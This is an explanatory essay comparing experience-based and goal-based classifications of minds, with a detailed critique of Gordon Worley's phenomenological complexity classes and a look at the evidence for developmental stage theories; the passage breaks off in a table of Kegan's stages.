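# Classifying minds by the contents of their experience rather than by their goals

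## What it means to sort minds by experience or by goals

An experience-based classification groups minds by the thoughts or experiences they can have. A goal-based classification groups them by what they aim at, how they choose their actions, or how effectively they bring outcomes about. A thermostat, a bat, a human being and a chess program can illustrate the difference, though philosophers dispute whether the thermostat and the chess program are minds at all.

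### Four cases sorted twice

Sorting by experience puts the human and the bat in the same class. Thomas Nagel made the bat the standard example of an animal whose experiences humans cannot imagine. On the usual view, the thermostat and the chess program fall outside this class because neither has any experiences.

The philosopher David Chalmers has questioned the thermostat's exclusion. In *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"* he looks for the function a system must perform to have experiences, and he finds the obvious candidates too demanding. Dogs and cats presumably have experiences they cannot report. A dog may also see things without having the concepts to think about its own seeing. Complexity alone explains nothing, because it can matter only through some function it makes possible. The essential function of human colour vision, it seems to Chalmers, is to draw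 certain distinctions and make the result available for controlling behaviour. A thermostat does the same with hot and cold. He concludes only that it is "just possible" that there is something it is like to be one.

John Searle objected that thermostats lack the structure that consciousness requires. Chalmers replied in The New York Review of Books that this was the claim at issue, and that Searle had given no argument for it. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to the information in a system. Brette, a critic of the theory, writes in *Notes on consciousness. (VIII) Is a thermostat conscious?* that it implies virtually everything is conscious to some degree, including thermostats. Chalmers's argument is more modest. It shows only that nobody has found an agreed criterion that would exclude the thermostat, which is not evidence that the thermostat feels anything. The same reasoning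 would cover the chess program, which draws far more distinctions and uses them to select moves.

Sorting by goals gives a different arrangement. A thermostat switches a heater on when the temperature falls below a set point. A typical chess program considers possible moves and replies, scores the resulting positions and plays the move with the best score. A human player does something similar, but also pursues many goals unrelated to chess. A hunting bat steers towards insects. All four belong together if the criterion is whether a thing steers towards some outcome. Sorting by whether it compares outcomes before it acts groups the human with the chess program and separates them from the thermostat, while the bat's place depends on how much of its hunting involves planning.

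| | Has experiences? | Compares outcomes before acting? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Usually no; Chalmers leaves it open | No |
| Chess program | Usually no | Yes |
| Bat | Yes | Uncertain |
| Human | Yes | Yes |

Some philosophers would object that nothing without experience has goals of its own. On their view, the only goals in these examples belong to the people who built the thermostat and wrote the program.

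### The terms

Experience, which philosophers also call "phenomenal consciousness", is what it is like for a subject to be in a state. Chalmers (1995) describes it as the subjective aspect of thinking and perceiving, which exists alongside the brain's information processing. The word "conscious" is ambiguous because it has many other uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness* (2004) lists several, including being awake, being aware of oneself, and being in a state whose information is available for guiding behaviour, whether or not the state feels like anything. A chess program's score for a position is available to the rest of the program in something like the last sense, so a person could call the program conscious without attributing any experience to it.

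Content is what a thought or experience is about, such as a red ball or tomorrow's rain. Phenomenal character is how an experience feels. Someone who looks at a coin and then runs a finger around its edge learns both times that the coin is round, but the two experiences feel very different. Content can also occur without any feeling. *Concepts and definitions of consciousness* (Rosenthal and Weisberg, 2025) gives the example of subliminal perception, in which a person perceives something unconsciously. Listing everything a mind can represent is therefore not enough to establish what it can experience. Phenomenal character also includes more than sensory qualities such as colours, tones and tastes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts under it much of the way experience is organised in space, in time and by concepts. Two animals might share every sensory quality and still differ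 in phenomenal character because only one of them experiences events as belonging to a remembered past.

A goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour or choices serve, and agency is the capacity to select actions in the light of goals. Optimisation is wider, and covers any process, with or without experience, that steers the world towards outcomes ranking high on some measure. The blog post *A taxanomy of strong optimzers; and "scaffolded optimizers"* quotes a more exact definition, in which a system tends to reach a target set of configurations from a larger set of starting configurations (the "basin of attraction"), and keeps this tendency when something disturbs it. For a heated room with a thermostat, the target set is the range of temperatures around the set point, the basin contains every starting temperature that the heater can correct, and an open window is a disturbance. The definition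 is broad enough to include a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl after a push. The post itself sets a stricter standard for agents, which must have reasons with the power to motivate them.

### Capacity and current state

A lasting classification of minds by experience has to be based on what each mind is capable of experiencing, rather than what it is experiencing at the moment. If current experience were the criterion, a woman in dreamless sleep would be grouped with the thermostat, then with the bat again when she woke. Her capacity for experience remains while she sleeps.

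The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a related distinction between calling an animal conscious because it can sense and respond to its surroundings and calling it conscious only while it is doing so. Neither use establishes whether the animal is capable of experience. Rosenthal and Weisberg warn against inferring conscious mental states from wakefulness, and suggest that the mental states of an awake frog or lizard might never be conscious.

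The word "capable" is ambiguous. A newborn is capable of thinking about prime numbers only in the sense that she will probably learn to. A blindfolded man is capable of seeing in a much stronger sense, because he only has to take off the blindfold. If potential for development counted, the newborn and a mathematician would belong to the same class, and a fertilised egg might too. It is more useful to count only what a mind could experience with its present organisation, given suitable surroundings and stimulation. A person may then change class while growing up or after an injury, but not by falling asleep. Sleep doesn't change how a person is classified by goals either, since a chess player still has her ambitions while she sleeps.

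Relying on capacities has a drawback, because observers learn of a capacity mainly when an animal uses it. An animal may show little sign of a capacity it has never had occasion to use, so its failure to show an ability in one setting is weak evidence that it lacks that ability.

### Four forms of classification

Classifications of minds take at least four forms, and each form carries a claim about how minds vary.

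- Separate types. Every mind belongs to exactly one group. The chemical elements are the model: no atom lies between chlorine, with seventeen protons, and argon, with eighteen. Anyone who holds that minds come in types of this strict sort must hold that there are no intermediate minds.
- Nested classes. Each class lies wholly inside a larger one, as a species lies inside a genus. Gordon Worley's eight classes of 2017, which concern the structure of experience, form a single nested series. A scheme like this fails if some mind has the property that marks an inner class and lacks the property that marks an outer one.
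- A partial order. Some pairs of minds have a ranking and others have none. Let E(x) be the set of experiences that mind x is capable of having, and rank y above x when E(y) contains everything in E(x) and more besides. If bats have experiences of echolocation that humans cannot have, and humans have thoughts that bats cannot have, then neither set contains the other and neither mind ranks above the other.
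- A set of dimensions. Each mind has a position on several scales at once, for example one for the richness of its vision and one for how far it can think ahead. The result is a profile instead of a rank.

One form can sometimes be converted into another. Dimensions give a partial order if we rank one mind above another when it scores at least as high on every scale and higher on at least one. We can also divide a scale into bands and call the bands types, but whoever divides it chooses the boundaries. Leibniz's theory of mind already allowed for smooth variation, with infinitely many degrees of consciousness, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

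Diagrams make such claims easier to compare. The blogger niplav (2019), in *Using Diagrams to Visualize Conceptions of Intelligence, Consciousness and Sentience*, draws a circle for each property, and the circle stands for all the minds that have it. Letters name the properties:

- IP, information-processing: the system has a complex internal state and responds to stimuli. A computer qualifies and a rock does not.
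- O, optimising: it optimises towards a given goal.
- I, intelligent: it has a model of the world and a goal, and it makes plans and carries them out.
- S, sentient: it can experience qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as red.
- AS, affectively sentient: some of its experiences are good or bad.
- C, conscious: it has a model of itself and can tell itself from the world.
- SP, sapient: it has wisdom and insight.

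Two further signs extend the notation. Writing X=Y inside one circle means that every mind with either property necessarily has the other. Writing ¬X means that the term X has no meaning of its own, and the sign goes inside whatever class X collapses into, or outside all the circles if there is no such class. (In logic the same sign means "not X", so a reader can easily mistake it.)

In the first of niplav's two sample models, every information-processing system is sentient, conscious and affectively sentient. Optimising and intelligence are the same thing, some information-processing systems have it, and some of those are sapient as well. In symbols:

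SP ⊂ (O=I) ⊂ (IP=S=C=AS)

The second model distinguishes more of the properties. Intelligent systems and sentient systems are different subsets of the information-processing class. C and AS both lie inside S, and SP lies where I, C and AS overlap. A chess program has an internal model of its small world, a goal and plans, so it plausibly counts as intelligent. Under the first model it must also be sentient, because it processes information, while the second model leaves open whether it is. Two people who accept different models could therefore agree on every fact about how the program works and still disagree about how to classify it.

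One of niplav's examples shows how easily the labels "conscious" and "sentient" can be confused. niplav offers the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being physically identical to a human but without any experience, as an example of something that isn't conscious. But the zombie would pass a mirror test just as its human twin would, and its brain would contain the same model of itself, so by niplav's own definition it should count as conscious but not sentient. *The intelligence-sentience orthogonality thesis* includes a related diagram that places particular minds inside overlapping circles, and reports low confidence in many of the placements. The diagram illustrates a view about which capacities can exist without the others, but provides no evidence for it.

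### When two classifications differ

Khalidi (1998), in *Natural Kinds and Crosscutting Categories*, reports Ian Hacking's view that the categories of two scientific taxonomies can relate in three ways. They can coincide, the categories of one can subdivide those of the other, or they can overlap. Two classifications of minds differ if one puts some pair of minds in the same category and the other puts them in different categories.

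The notation x ~E y means that minds x and y belong to the same experience-based class, and x ~G y means that they belong to the same goal-based class.

- The classifications are identical if, for every pair, x ~E y exactly when x ~G y.
- The experience-based one is finer if x ~E y always brings x ~G y with it and the reverse sometimes fails. Swapping E and G gives the condition for the goal-based one to be finer.
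- They cross-cut if some pair falls together under E and apart under G, and some other pair falls together under G and apart under E.

Two classifications differ if one of them groups a pair of things that the other separates. They cross-cut only if each groups a pair that the other separates. Khalidi gives a biological example. Fleas and tapeworms are both parasites, but only fleas are insects. Fleas and flies are both insects, but only fleas are parasites.

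The four original cases show the same pattern on the usual placements. Neither the thermostat nor the chess program has experience, but only the program compares outcomes. The chess program and the human both compare outcomes, but only the human has experience. This result depends on the disputed entries, however. If the thermostat and the program do have some experience, all four cases belong to the class of things with experience, and at this level of detail the goal-based classification only subdivides that class. If the two machines have no experience and only subjects of experience can have goals, dividing things by whether they have goals produces the same groups as dividing them by experience, with the bat and the human in one and the machines in the other.

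The choice of which minds to test also matters. Even if every animal with a heart turned out to have kidneys, having a heart and having kidneys would still be different properties. The philosopher Aaron Sloman's phrase "the space of possible minds" covers more than actual minds, and a speaker at Edge takes it to include extraterrestrial minds, artificial ones and forms of evolved intelligence that have never occurred. In principle, a pair from anywhere in that space is enough to show that two classifications differ. An actual pair is better evidence, because people can describe minds that turn out to be impossible.

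The test works directly on separate types. With nested classes, each mind can be assigned to the innermost class that contains it. With partial orders and dimensions, few pairs of minds match exactly, so comparing rankings is more informative. This means looking for a pair of minds, x and y, where x ranks above y on one scheme but ranks below y, or is not ranked against it, on the other.

### What makes a grouping more than a list

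Listing kinds of minds is easy. Kevin Kelly did so on his blog The Technium, and warned that his entries were in no order, might contradict one another, and mixed examples with classes. Such a list can stimulate the imagination, but a reader who learns that a mind is on it learns little else about that mind.

A useful grouping supports predictions because its members share properties beyond the one used to pick them out. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts categories such as "water", "dog" and "hurricane" with an arbitrary class such as round and green things. Someone who learns that an animal is a dog can infer a great deal about its body and habits, but almost nothing else follows from learning that a thing is round and green. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) repeats John Stuart Mill's example of white things, which share a natural property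 but do not form a kind. "Minds that can feel pain" might be a useful grouping or might resemble white things, depending on what else such minds have in common.

A stricter tradition adds that genuine kinds form a hierarchy, so two kinds can overlap only if one lies inside the other. On this view, classifications of minds by experience and by goals could not both be genuine if they cross-cut. Khalidi rejects the requirement, citing overlapping kinds such as parasites and insects. Hacking defended it by denying that the problem categories are real kinds. "Poison" cuts across "vegetable" and "mineral", but he held that a real kind must have an inexhaustible number of things to find out about it, and that poison does not. John Dupré goes further than Khalidi and holds that the world supports countless cross-cutting classifications, each legitimate for some interest. The counterexamples seem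 strong enough that cross-cutting should not disqualify a classification of minds, though each grouping must still be justified by what we can infer from it.

A classification also needs a way to check which minds belong in each group, and this is easier for groups based on goals, at least when the goals are simple. An experimenter can start a system from different conditions, disturb it, and see whether it returns to the same outcomes, without settling whether it feels anything. For experience, Rosenthal and Weisberg regard evidence that a subject is aware of a mental state as prime evidence that the state is conscious. Adult humans can provide such evidence by describing what they are aware of, but bats cannot. A chess program could print "I see the board", but that would not be evidence of awareness if its programmer had simply written it to print those words.

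## Worley's eight classes of minds by the structure of their experience

In March 2017 the blogger Gordon Worley proposed sorting minds by how complex an object they can experience, regardless of what the experience feels like. *Phenomenological Complexity Classes* (Worley, 2017) describes eight nested classes, each adding one kind of experience to the class before it. Any two minds therefore either belong to the same class or one ranks above the other. The post appeared on his blog, Map and Territory, and on LessWrong, a community site devoted to rationality.

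### The problem Worley set himself

Worley describes two occasions on which, as he saw it, his thinking changed in kind. As a teenager he adopted one complete philosophy after another, including libertarianism, Objectivism and a popular form of Stoicism, and dropped each when arguments defeated it. At eighteen he realised that he had wanted these systems to make the world behave as he wished, not to help him understand it. Eleven years later, after studying decision theory during an unfinished mathematics doctorate, he realised that he could choose to leave an unhappy marriage. In 2014 two people at a party told him about Robert Kegan, a psychologist who describes five stages in how people make sense of themselves and the world. Kegan's stages seemed to him to explain both changes.

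Two remembered episodes in one adult's life are weak evidence for a classification of all minds. That adult could already think about whole philosophies, so the episodes are relevant to the upper end of the series at most.

More broadly, Worley wanted one series that would cover clocks, cats, children and adults. Kegan wrote only about people, so he has nothing to offer on how a clock differs from a cat. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, wrote about control systems in general in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and *I Am a Strange Loop*, and explored the boundary between mechanical and living ones. On Worley's reading, though, he treated humans as a single category and has little to offer on how a child differs from an adult. Worley took complexity to be the idea the two writers had in common.

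### "Experience" without feeling

Phenomenology is the branch of philosophy that studies experience from the subject's point of view. Worley takes from it the principle that every experience is had by a subject and is of an object. He writes the combination as {subject, experience, object}, so a girl who sees a ball gives {girl, seeing, ball}. The braces are a minor mistake, because in mathematics they mark a set, in which order and repetition don't count. If a girl sees herself, {girl, seeing, girl} would be the same set as {girl, seeing}. The scheme needs ordered triples, so replacing the braces would fix the notation.

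Worley uses "experience" to mean any causal influence of one thing on another, and compares this to the way physicists say "observe" when information passes between two objects. He calls a subject's experience of itself "consciousness", and treats the word as another name for feedback. A thermostat is conscious in this sense, because switching on the heater changes the temperature that the thermostat responds to next.

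A rock qualifies too, because its parts act on one another and keep its molecular structure stable for thousands of years. Trees grow, stop growing when they reach their limits, and recover from damage. Worley finds rough equivalents in rocks, which can fuse with other rocks, stop when nothing is left nearby to fuse with, and settle into more stable arrangements. He grants that a tree's behaviour takes more information to describe, but he considers it the same general sort of activity at a different scale, so he puts rocks and trees in the same class.

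Worley's conclusion about rocks follows from a definition and does not imply that rocks feel anything. Chalmers's argument about the thermostat, by contrast, concerned experience in the ordinary philosophical sense.

Worley calls a subject's experience of its own experiences "meta-experience", which is closer to what people usually mean by "consciousness". A subject without it has only "flat" experience, so it reacts to the world but not to its own reactions. Worley attributes meta-experience to humans. Citing the belief of many experts, he also attributes it to mammals at least, and probably to most four-limbed animals and to cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses. He says that only brains have it on Earth so far, though he allows that there may be a case for a rudimentary form in some advanced software.

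If a dog can see without being able to think about its own seeing, as Chalmers suggested, its experience is flat and Worley's scheme puts it in the same class as rocks and clocks. Worley avoids this result by assuming that mammals have meta-experience. But any animal that feels without reflecting would still share a class with things that feel nothing, which is a poor grouping for most purposes.

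### The series from nothing to holons

Strictly speaking, the classes contain types of triple, not minds. The lowest class is empty, and each later class adds one type. A mind can be placed in the smallest class that contains every type of triple it can enter.

| Class | What it adds | Examples or parallels Worley gives |
|---|---|---|
| NE, no experience | Nothing | Physical states with no causal links |
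| OE, outward experience | Experience of an object other than the subject | Physical states with causal links |
| FE, flat experience | Experience of any object, including the subject itself | Rocks, trees, clocks |
| T, things | Meta-experience of isolated things | A baby; Kegan's stage 1 |
| TR, things in relationship | Meta-experience of relations between things | Kegan's stage 2 |
| S, systems | Meta-experience of a whole made of related things | Most people before the sixteenth century |
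| SR, systems in relationship | Meta-experience of relations between systems | Modern and post-modern cultures |
| H, holons | Meta-experience of wholes that contain related systems | Kegan's stage 5, under 1% of adults |

The two lowest classes have no everyday members. Worley illustrates them with vectors in a state space, each a list of numbers that describes the complete state of a physical system at one instant. Without causation, no state leads to another, so there is no experience even in his wide sense. With causation, a state carries traces of earlier ones. Worley calls these earlier states the subject's "past selves", but his definition of outward experience requires an object that is not the subject. If past selves count as the subject, states with causation belong in the third class, and the second is left without its only example. Everything that physics treats as a thing, down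 to quarks, has at least flat experience.

Meta-experience begins with the fourth class. A thing, in the technical sense used here, is the simplest object that a subject can meta-experience. It is isolated, has no parts, and carries all its qualities as an inseparable essence. Worley's example is a baby who can experience a person or a ball but not a person looking at a ball. That would require the baby to take in someone else's triple, {person, looking, ball}, but its world contains only separate objects that cannot affect one another. He offers the baby as an illustration and cites no observation of one.

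The fifth class adds relations between things. Worley pictures it as a hypergraph, a diagram in which points stand for things and a link can join any number of points. A subject at this level can follow each link but cannot consider the whole diagram. If it tries, it fuses everything into another indivisible thing, much as distant trees in a cartoon merge into a single green mass.

The sixth class adds systems, which have a boundary like a thing but can still be taken apart. The subject sees a forest and still sees that it is made of trees. Worley's mathematical example is connectivity, which is whether a path leads from every point of the diagram to every other. Connectivity belongs to no single point or link, so he argues that a mind must be able to consider the whole diagram at once to think about it.

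Worley associates this class with traditional cultures and suggests that most people before the sixteenth century had no experiences beyond it. In Worley's account, the seventh class, relations between systems, came with modernity, when complete worldviews such as communism and capitalism began to compete and people had to compare them in whole and in part. The post gives no historical evidence for the suggestion about earlier people. Herodotus compared Greek and Indian funeral customs in the fifth century BC and concluded that every people prefers its own. One Greek historian doesn't refute a claim about most people, but he shows that the ability existed. If a medieval farmer would have learned to compare worldviews in a cosmopolitan city, she already had the capacity and only lacked the opportunity to use it, so a classification by capacity would put her in the seventh class.

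Worley's argument for the last class is his weakest. "Holon" is the writer Arthur Koestler's term for something that is both a whole and a part of a larger whole. Holons can contain systems and their relations without reducing the systems to things. Many people find post-modern thought unsatisfying and turn to nihilism, which suggests to Worley that relations between systems leave something out and that people need holons. But people can be dissatisfied with a view because it is false or because it is true and unwelcome, so their dissatisfaction is weak evidence about the structure of their thoughts. Citing research by Kegan and his collaborator Lisa Lahey, Worley reports that under 1% of adults reach the corresponding stage, rarely before forty. He leaves open whether the class contains every possible meta-experience.

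### One series or two scales

The criterion for moving up a class changes between flat experience and things. The step up to the fourth class depends on whether a subject experiences its own experiences. Each later step depends only on how much structure the object has.

The definitions don't tie the structure of what a mind represents to whether it experiences its own processing. A chess program represents a bishop attacking a knight, which is a relation between two things, and its score for a position depends on the whole arrangement of pieces. The structure of what it represents puts it in at least the fifth class and arguably the sixth. But if it has no experience of its own processing, its experience is flat and it belongs in the third class, along with rocks. Conversely, a creature might be vividly aware of its own sensations and never relate any two of them.

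If both combinations are possible, minds vary on two scales, and a single nested series cannot show where a mind falls on both. Worley could reply that representing a relation requires meta-experience. His reasoning hints at this, because he holds that a subject without meta-experience cannot pick out the members of a triple as such. But a system can respond to a relation without recognizing it as a relation. For example, the program moves its knight when the bishop attacks it, and it doesn't need a concept of attack to do so.

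### The comparison with computational complexity

Worley took the name "complexity class" from computer science, where it refers to a set of problems that a given kind of machine can solve within a given limit on some resource. Mole (2025), in *Computational Complexity*, explains that computer scientists measure a task's complexity by how many simple logical operations it would take. The class P, for example, contains the yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer, can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

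Worley's classes have no counterpart to any of the three. He asks the reader to imagine an abstract subject that can do whatever any member of a class can do, as a Turing machine can stand in for real computers, but he doesn't say what operations this subject performs or what would count as its input. He defines phenomenological complexity as the simplest way in which a subject experiences an object, and gives no procedure for deciding which of two ways is simpler. This complexity can't be length of description, another measure he mentions, because he puts rocks and trees in one class while agreeing that trees take longer to describe.

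Worley had no standard measure of complexity to use. In *Criteria for Conceptual and Operational Notions of Complexity*, Chu (2008) found that researchers still had not agreed on what complexity is after more than two decades of studying complex systems.

Computer scientists also compare problems by reduction, which means finding an efficient procedure that turns every case of one problem into a case of another. The second problem is then at least as hard as the first, because anyone who could solve the second could use it to solve the first. A corresponding method for minds would convert any experience of one type into an experience of another type while preserving whatever matters about it. Worley proposes no such conversion, and without one it is hard to say whether experiencing a system is more complex than experiencing a relation or just different.

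Worley asserts that each class is a proper subset of the next, which means that the next always contains something new. This is true only if the earlier types of triple cannot reproduce each new type, which he states without proving. In computer science, it is often difficult to prove that one class is larger than another. The class P contains the problems a machine can solve quickly, and NP contains those whose positive answers it can check quickly when given the right evidence. It is easy to prove that P lies inside NP, but decades of work have not settled whether NP contains anything more.

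Worley wanted differences in kind, but one of his comparisons involves machines that differ only in how long they take to solve a problem. He likens the extra levels within meta-experience to the discovery that deterministic Turing machines do not define the broadest complexity class. A non-deterministic machine can follow many possible continuations at once. A deterministic machine can imitate it by trying the continuations in turn, so it solves exactly the same problems, though it may need far longer.

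Worley was open about much of this. He writes that the theory lacks a rigorous mathematical foundation, that he was trying to build one, and that he did not know whether he would finish. The classes can still be useful as a description, but their name implies more precision than they had.

### The encoding objection

A mind that can experience only unstructured things might still reproduce the experiences of a mind that experiences relations, by using a separate thing for each arrangement. How fundamentally the fourth and fifth classes differ depends on whether this is possible and how many resources it would take.

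Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla are in a room with a mirror, and within a minute each may or may not look at any of the three, including themselves. There are 3 × 3 = 9 ordered pairs, each with a yes or no answer, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns of looking. A mind with relations can describe all of them with four ideas: the three people and "looks at". A mind limited to unstructured things could tell the patterns apart only by having 512 unrelated primitives, as if every pattern were a different colour.

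It could do this, so in a room of three people the limit is one of cost. Neither mind even needs more memory to record which pattern occurred, because a number from 1 to 512 takes nine binary digits and so do nine yes-or-no answers. What differs is the stock of primitives, and it grows very fast:

| People | Yes-or-no facts | Possible patterns | Ideas needed with relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 512 | 4 |
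| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 5 |
| 5 | 25 | 33,554,432 | 6 |
| 10 | 100 | About 1.27 × 10³⁰ | 11 |

Learning is also harder without relations. Anna looks at Ben in exactly half of the 512 patterns. A mind with relations can learn one rule, such as "when Anna looks at Ben, he smiles". A mind without relations has to learn it 256 times, because its primitives have nothing in common that would let it apply the lesson from one to another. When a fourth person comes in, each old pattern splits into 128 new ones and the learning starts again. No animal could manage this for long, so in practice a difficulty of this size is much like an inability.

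A difference in kind does appear if the number of things has no upper limit, because the rule for building patterns from people and "looks at" then produces more patterns than any finite stock of primitives can cover. Connectivity is a sharper example, one level up. A group of three people is connected if, in at least two of its three pairs, at least one person looks at the other. Of the 512 possible patterns, 432 pass this test. A mind that handles relations can apply it without any grasp of systems, because it involves only particular pairs. However, logicians have proved that no single statement limited to individual members and the links between them can define connectivity for groups of every size. The statement has to refer to sets of members, or to paths of unlimited length.

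That theorem supports Worley's intuition about connectivity, and it is the sort of result his scheme needed. But it applies to minds only if we assume that a mind of the fifth class can form only statements about individuals and links. It also requires groups of unlimited size, whereas every actual brain is finite, and even a person who understands relations will lose track of a large enough crowd. Finite minds still differ in the resources they need to do the same things, and some of these differences are enormous.

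A defender of the classes could answer that the objection is about what a mind can tell apart, while the classes are about what it experiences. A baby with a special primitive for "person looking at ball" would react correctly to the scene without experiencing a person or a ball in it. This seems right, and it preserves the distinction between the classes. But it also makes the distinction harder to test, because a baby's ability to tell two scenes apart would no longer show which class it belongs to. An experimenter would need to look at how learning transfers. If a baby who has learned something from a person looking at a ball immediately applies it to a person looking at a cup, 512 unrelated primitives are a poor explanation.

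### What the classes leave out

None of Worley's eight definitions includes sensory quality. A girl who sees a ball and a girl who feels the same ball in the dark are both experiencing a thing. A bat that locates a moth by echo and a cat that locates a mouse by sight may also be experiencing the same structure, and if so, the scheme can't distinguish them. Nagel's question about what it is like to be a bat therefore can't be stated in the scheme's terms. The definitions also leave out valence, so two creatures with the same grasp of relations could belong to the same class even if one suffers and the other feels nothing unpleasant.

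So the scheme sorts minds by the structure of content, not by phenomenal character. Content can occur without feeling, so putting a mind in a high class would not prove that it feels anything, unless meta-experience guarantees feeling.

Structure may also be the wrong variable for Worley's opening question about the clock and the person. Deacon and Koutroufinis (2012), in *Information, complexity, and dynamic depth*, ask why computers differ so radically from brains in phenomenology, and argue that the number of elements or operations does not explain it. They propose measuring how convoluted a system's internal causes are and how hierarchical its dynamics are, which they describe as largely independent of structural complexity. On this view, a program could represent systems within systems and still differ from a brain in the way that matters for phenomenology. Because their measure concerns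 how a system works, while Worley's classes depend on what a mind can take as an object, the two could easily rank the same pair of minds in opposite orders.

### The comments of 2017

In a comment on the LessWrong version of the post, an anonymous reader summarised the argument and called the attempt to ground it in complexity classes "sketchy". Worley apologised and said he had cut the strongest formal parts because developing them would probably take months. He also said he had a sketch of a mathematical approach that treated phenomenology as topology over state space.

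In the same thread, the commenter objected that people who could follow the post had probably already passed the levels it described, so it would not help anyone reach a higher one. Worley thought that the effort to understand it might bring some progress, but said he would not use it to teach. He advised people to face particular fears and give up particular hopes until their worldview broke down, then to rebuild it and repeat the process until no assumptions were left. He agreed with the commenter that working with people in person would be more effective than writing for them.

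One reader, CronoDAS, could not decide whether the post was "advanced wisdom or nonsense". Another, MrMind, replied that it was neither. He wrote that classification systems are easy to invent and are worth having only if they simplify matters in a way that allows new or better behaviour, and he could not see what this one was relevant for. A third, Elo, thought it might become valuable later, for discussing the concept and perhaps for a mathematical proof. MrMind agreed that it might, but said the article did not yet contain that value.

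MrMind's standard is a fair test of Worley's classification because Worley wanted to use the classification. He had a partial answer, since he says he used Kegan's ideas to predict and explain the behaviour of friends and coworkers, but he reports no predictions that a reader could check. The value of the lower classes is more doubtful, because we learn almost nothing about an object from knowing that it shares a class with both rocks and trees.

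A month later Sarah Constantin raised a related doubt about stage theories in general. *are adult developmental stages real* (2017) surveys several of them, from Jean Piaget's theory of childhood to Kegan's. She granted that a ladder of maturity is a powerful story that can explain conflicts and motivate people to improve, but she wanted such theories to be more than interesting. Worley conceded that theories like his use a method that will not meet scientific standards of proof, and pointed to the psychologist Michael Commons, who had built a similar hierarchy by classifying behaviour. In June 2017 Worley added a note to the original post describing his upper classes as a "type-based approach" to the same kind of complexity.

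### The revision of 2020

Worley later changed his mind about rocks. In *Form and Feedback in Phenomenology*, which GreaterWrong's *Ontology* index dates to January 2018, he discussed a steam engine with a governor, a device that closes the steam valve when the engine runs too fast and opens it when the engine slows. He now called such an engine "cybernetic" and reserved "conscious" for things that also experience themselves as themselves, through feedback nested inside feedback, though he still held that rocks have feedback. In the next instalment he argued that nested feedback occurs everywhere, so all things are conscious, and a rock merely has an amount close to zero. But if nested feedback gives a subject experience of its own experience, and rocks have a little of it, then the most important distinction in the 2017 series, between flat experience and meta-experience, is only a matter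 of degree.

Worley again drew a line between things with and without thought in *A Model of Ontological Development*, which GreaterWrong's *developmental psychology* index dates to 31 December 2020. He presented the model as roughly a second version of the classes, but its eight stages, numbered 0 to 7, differ from the original eight. Stage 0 contains rocks, fertilised eggs and circuits whose signals run in only one direction. He now wrote that these have no feedback and therefore no information and no thought. Stages 1 to 5 correspond broadly to things, things in relationship, systems, systems in relationship and holons. In 2017 he had thought holons might complete the series, but the model adds relations between systems of systems as stage 6 and a further whole containing them as stage 7.

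No longer attributing feedback to rocks brings the scheme closer to common sense, but the new boundary creates other problems. A fertilised egg regulates its own chemistry and controls when it divides, which is feedback in the ordinary engineering sense. The thermostat is harder to place than before. It has feedback, so it cannot belong to stage 0, but stage 1 is where self-awareness begins and a mind starts to perceive the world as objects. The series therefore has no place for a thermostat unless thermostats are self-aware.

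Worley also reclassified the baby, writing that he had overestimated how much a mind could do with isolated things alone, and that children leave stage 1 before they can talk. The revision also treats a stage as a pattern in someone's thoughts rather than a fixed property of the person. People keep having simpler thoughts after they become capable of complex ones, and they may understand a new structure in one part of life without applying it in another.

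Two remarks in the revision bear on the encoding objection. Worley says that a person at one stage can, with great effort, do what would come easily one or two stages later, much as a clever student can solve some algebra problems without algebra. He also regards stages beyond the seventh as possible but unnecessary, because a mind at stage 7 can handle further levels of nesting over a series of thoughts, and a higher stage would only fit one more level into a single thought. Both remarks treat the difference between stages as largely a matter of efficiency. If a series of thoughts can stand in for an eighth stage, a critic may ask why it could not stand in for some of the earlier ones. Worley's answer is that three levels of structure are enough to handle unlimited nesting and fewer are not, but, as in 2017, he gives no proof of this.

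Worley called the new version useful but unscientific, and probably wrong as a literal account of how minds operate. He was firm, however, that nobody can skip a stage. When someone appears to have skipped one, he wrote, the observer has more likely placed that person too high. A child who understood systems but could not relate two things would be a counterexample to the nested order, but an observer who followed this advice would conclude that the child had never understood systems.

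## Evidence from developmental psychology for ordered stages of thought

Since Jean Piaget published his observations of children, psychologists have tested claims like Worley's rule that nobody can skip a stage of development. Piaget described four stages, from the infant's coordination of hand and eye to the abstract logic of adolescence. He held that children go through them in a fixed order and at particular ages, and gain all the skills of a stage together.

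Little of the evidence for ordered stages has held up. In her review *are adult developmental stages real*, Sarah Constantin compares studies of conservation, the understanding that an amount stays the same when its shape changes. One researcher found that half of her five- and six-year-olds understood this about quantity, while two other studies found that children understand it at eight or nine. Nobody has found that the skills of a stage arrive together across different subject matter. Piaget thought that young babies do not understand that hidden objects still exist, but four-month-olds stare longer when an object behind a screen appears to do something impossible. *The Evolution of Developmental Theories Since Piaget* identifies nine theoretical views that arose in reaction to parts of his theory. Constantin accepts only the weaker claims that children's skills increase with age, that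 some skills tend to come before others, and that a child who has one skill often has similar ones.

Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning have better support. He asked people about invented dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and scored the reasons they gave. Of 20 later studies that compared people of different ages, 85% found higher stages in older people, and none found a gap in the middle of the series. Constantin also cites studies in which children usually moved through the stages one at a time. So a fixed order seems possible in at least one area of thought. But Kohlberg measured how people talk about morality, which may have little to do with how they make decisions.

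### Kegan's stages and the subject-object interview

Kegan's stages are closer to Worley's classes, because Kegan also orders people by what they can take as an object, meaning something they can step back from and reflect on. A person is "subject to" whatever she is embedded in and looks through without noticing. *Meaning-Making Models of Development* quotes his view that each stage results from "a given subject-object balance".

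| Stage | Embedded in | Able to reflect on | Usual age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Impulses | Reflexes, sensations, movements | Toddlers |
| 2 | Needs and wishes | Impulses | Schoolchildren |
| 3 | Relationships with others | Needs and wishes | Young teenagers |
| 4 | Personal autonomy | Relationships with others | Young adults |

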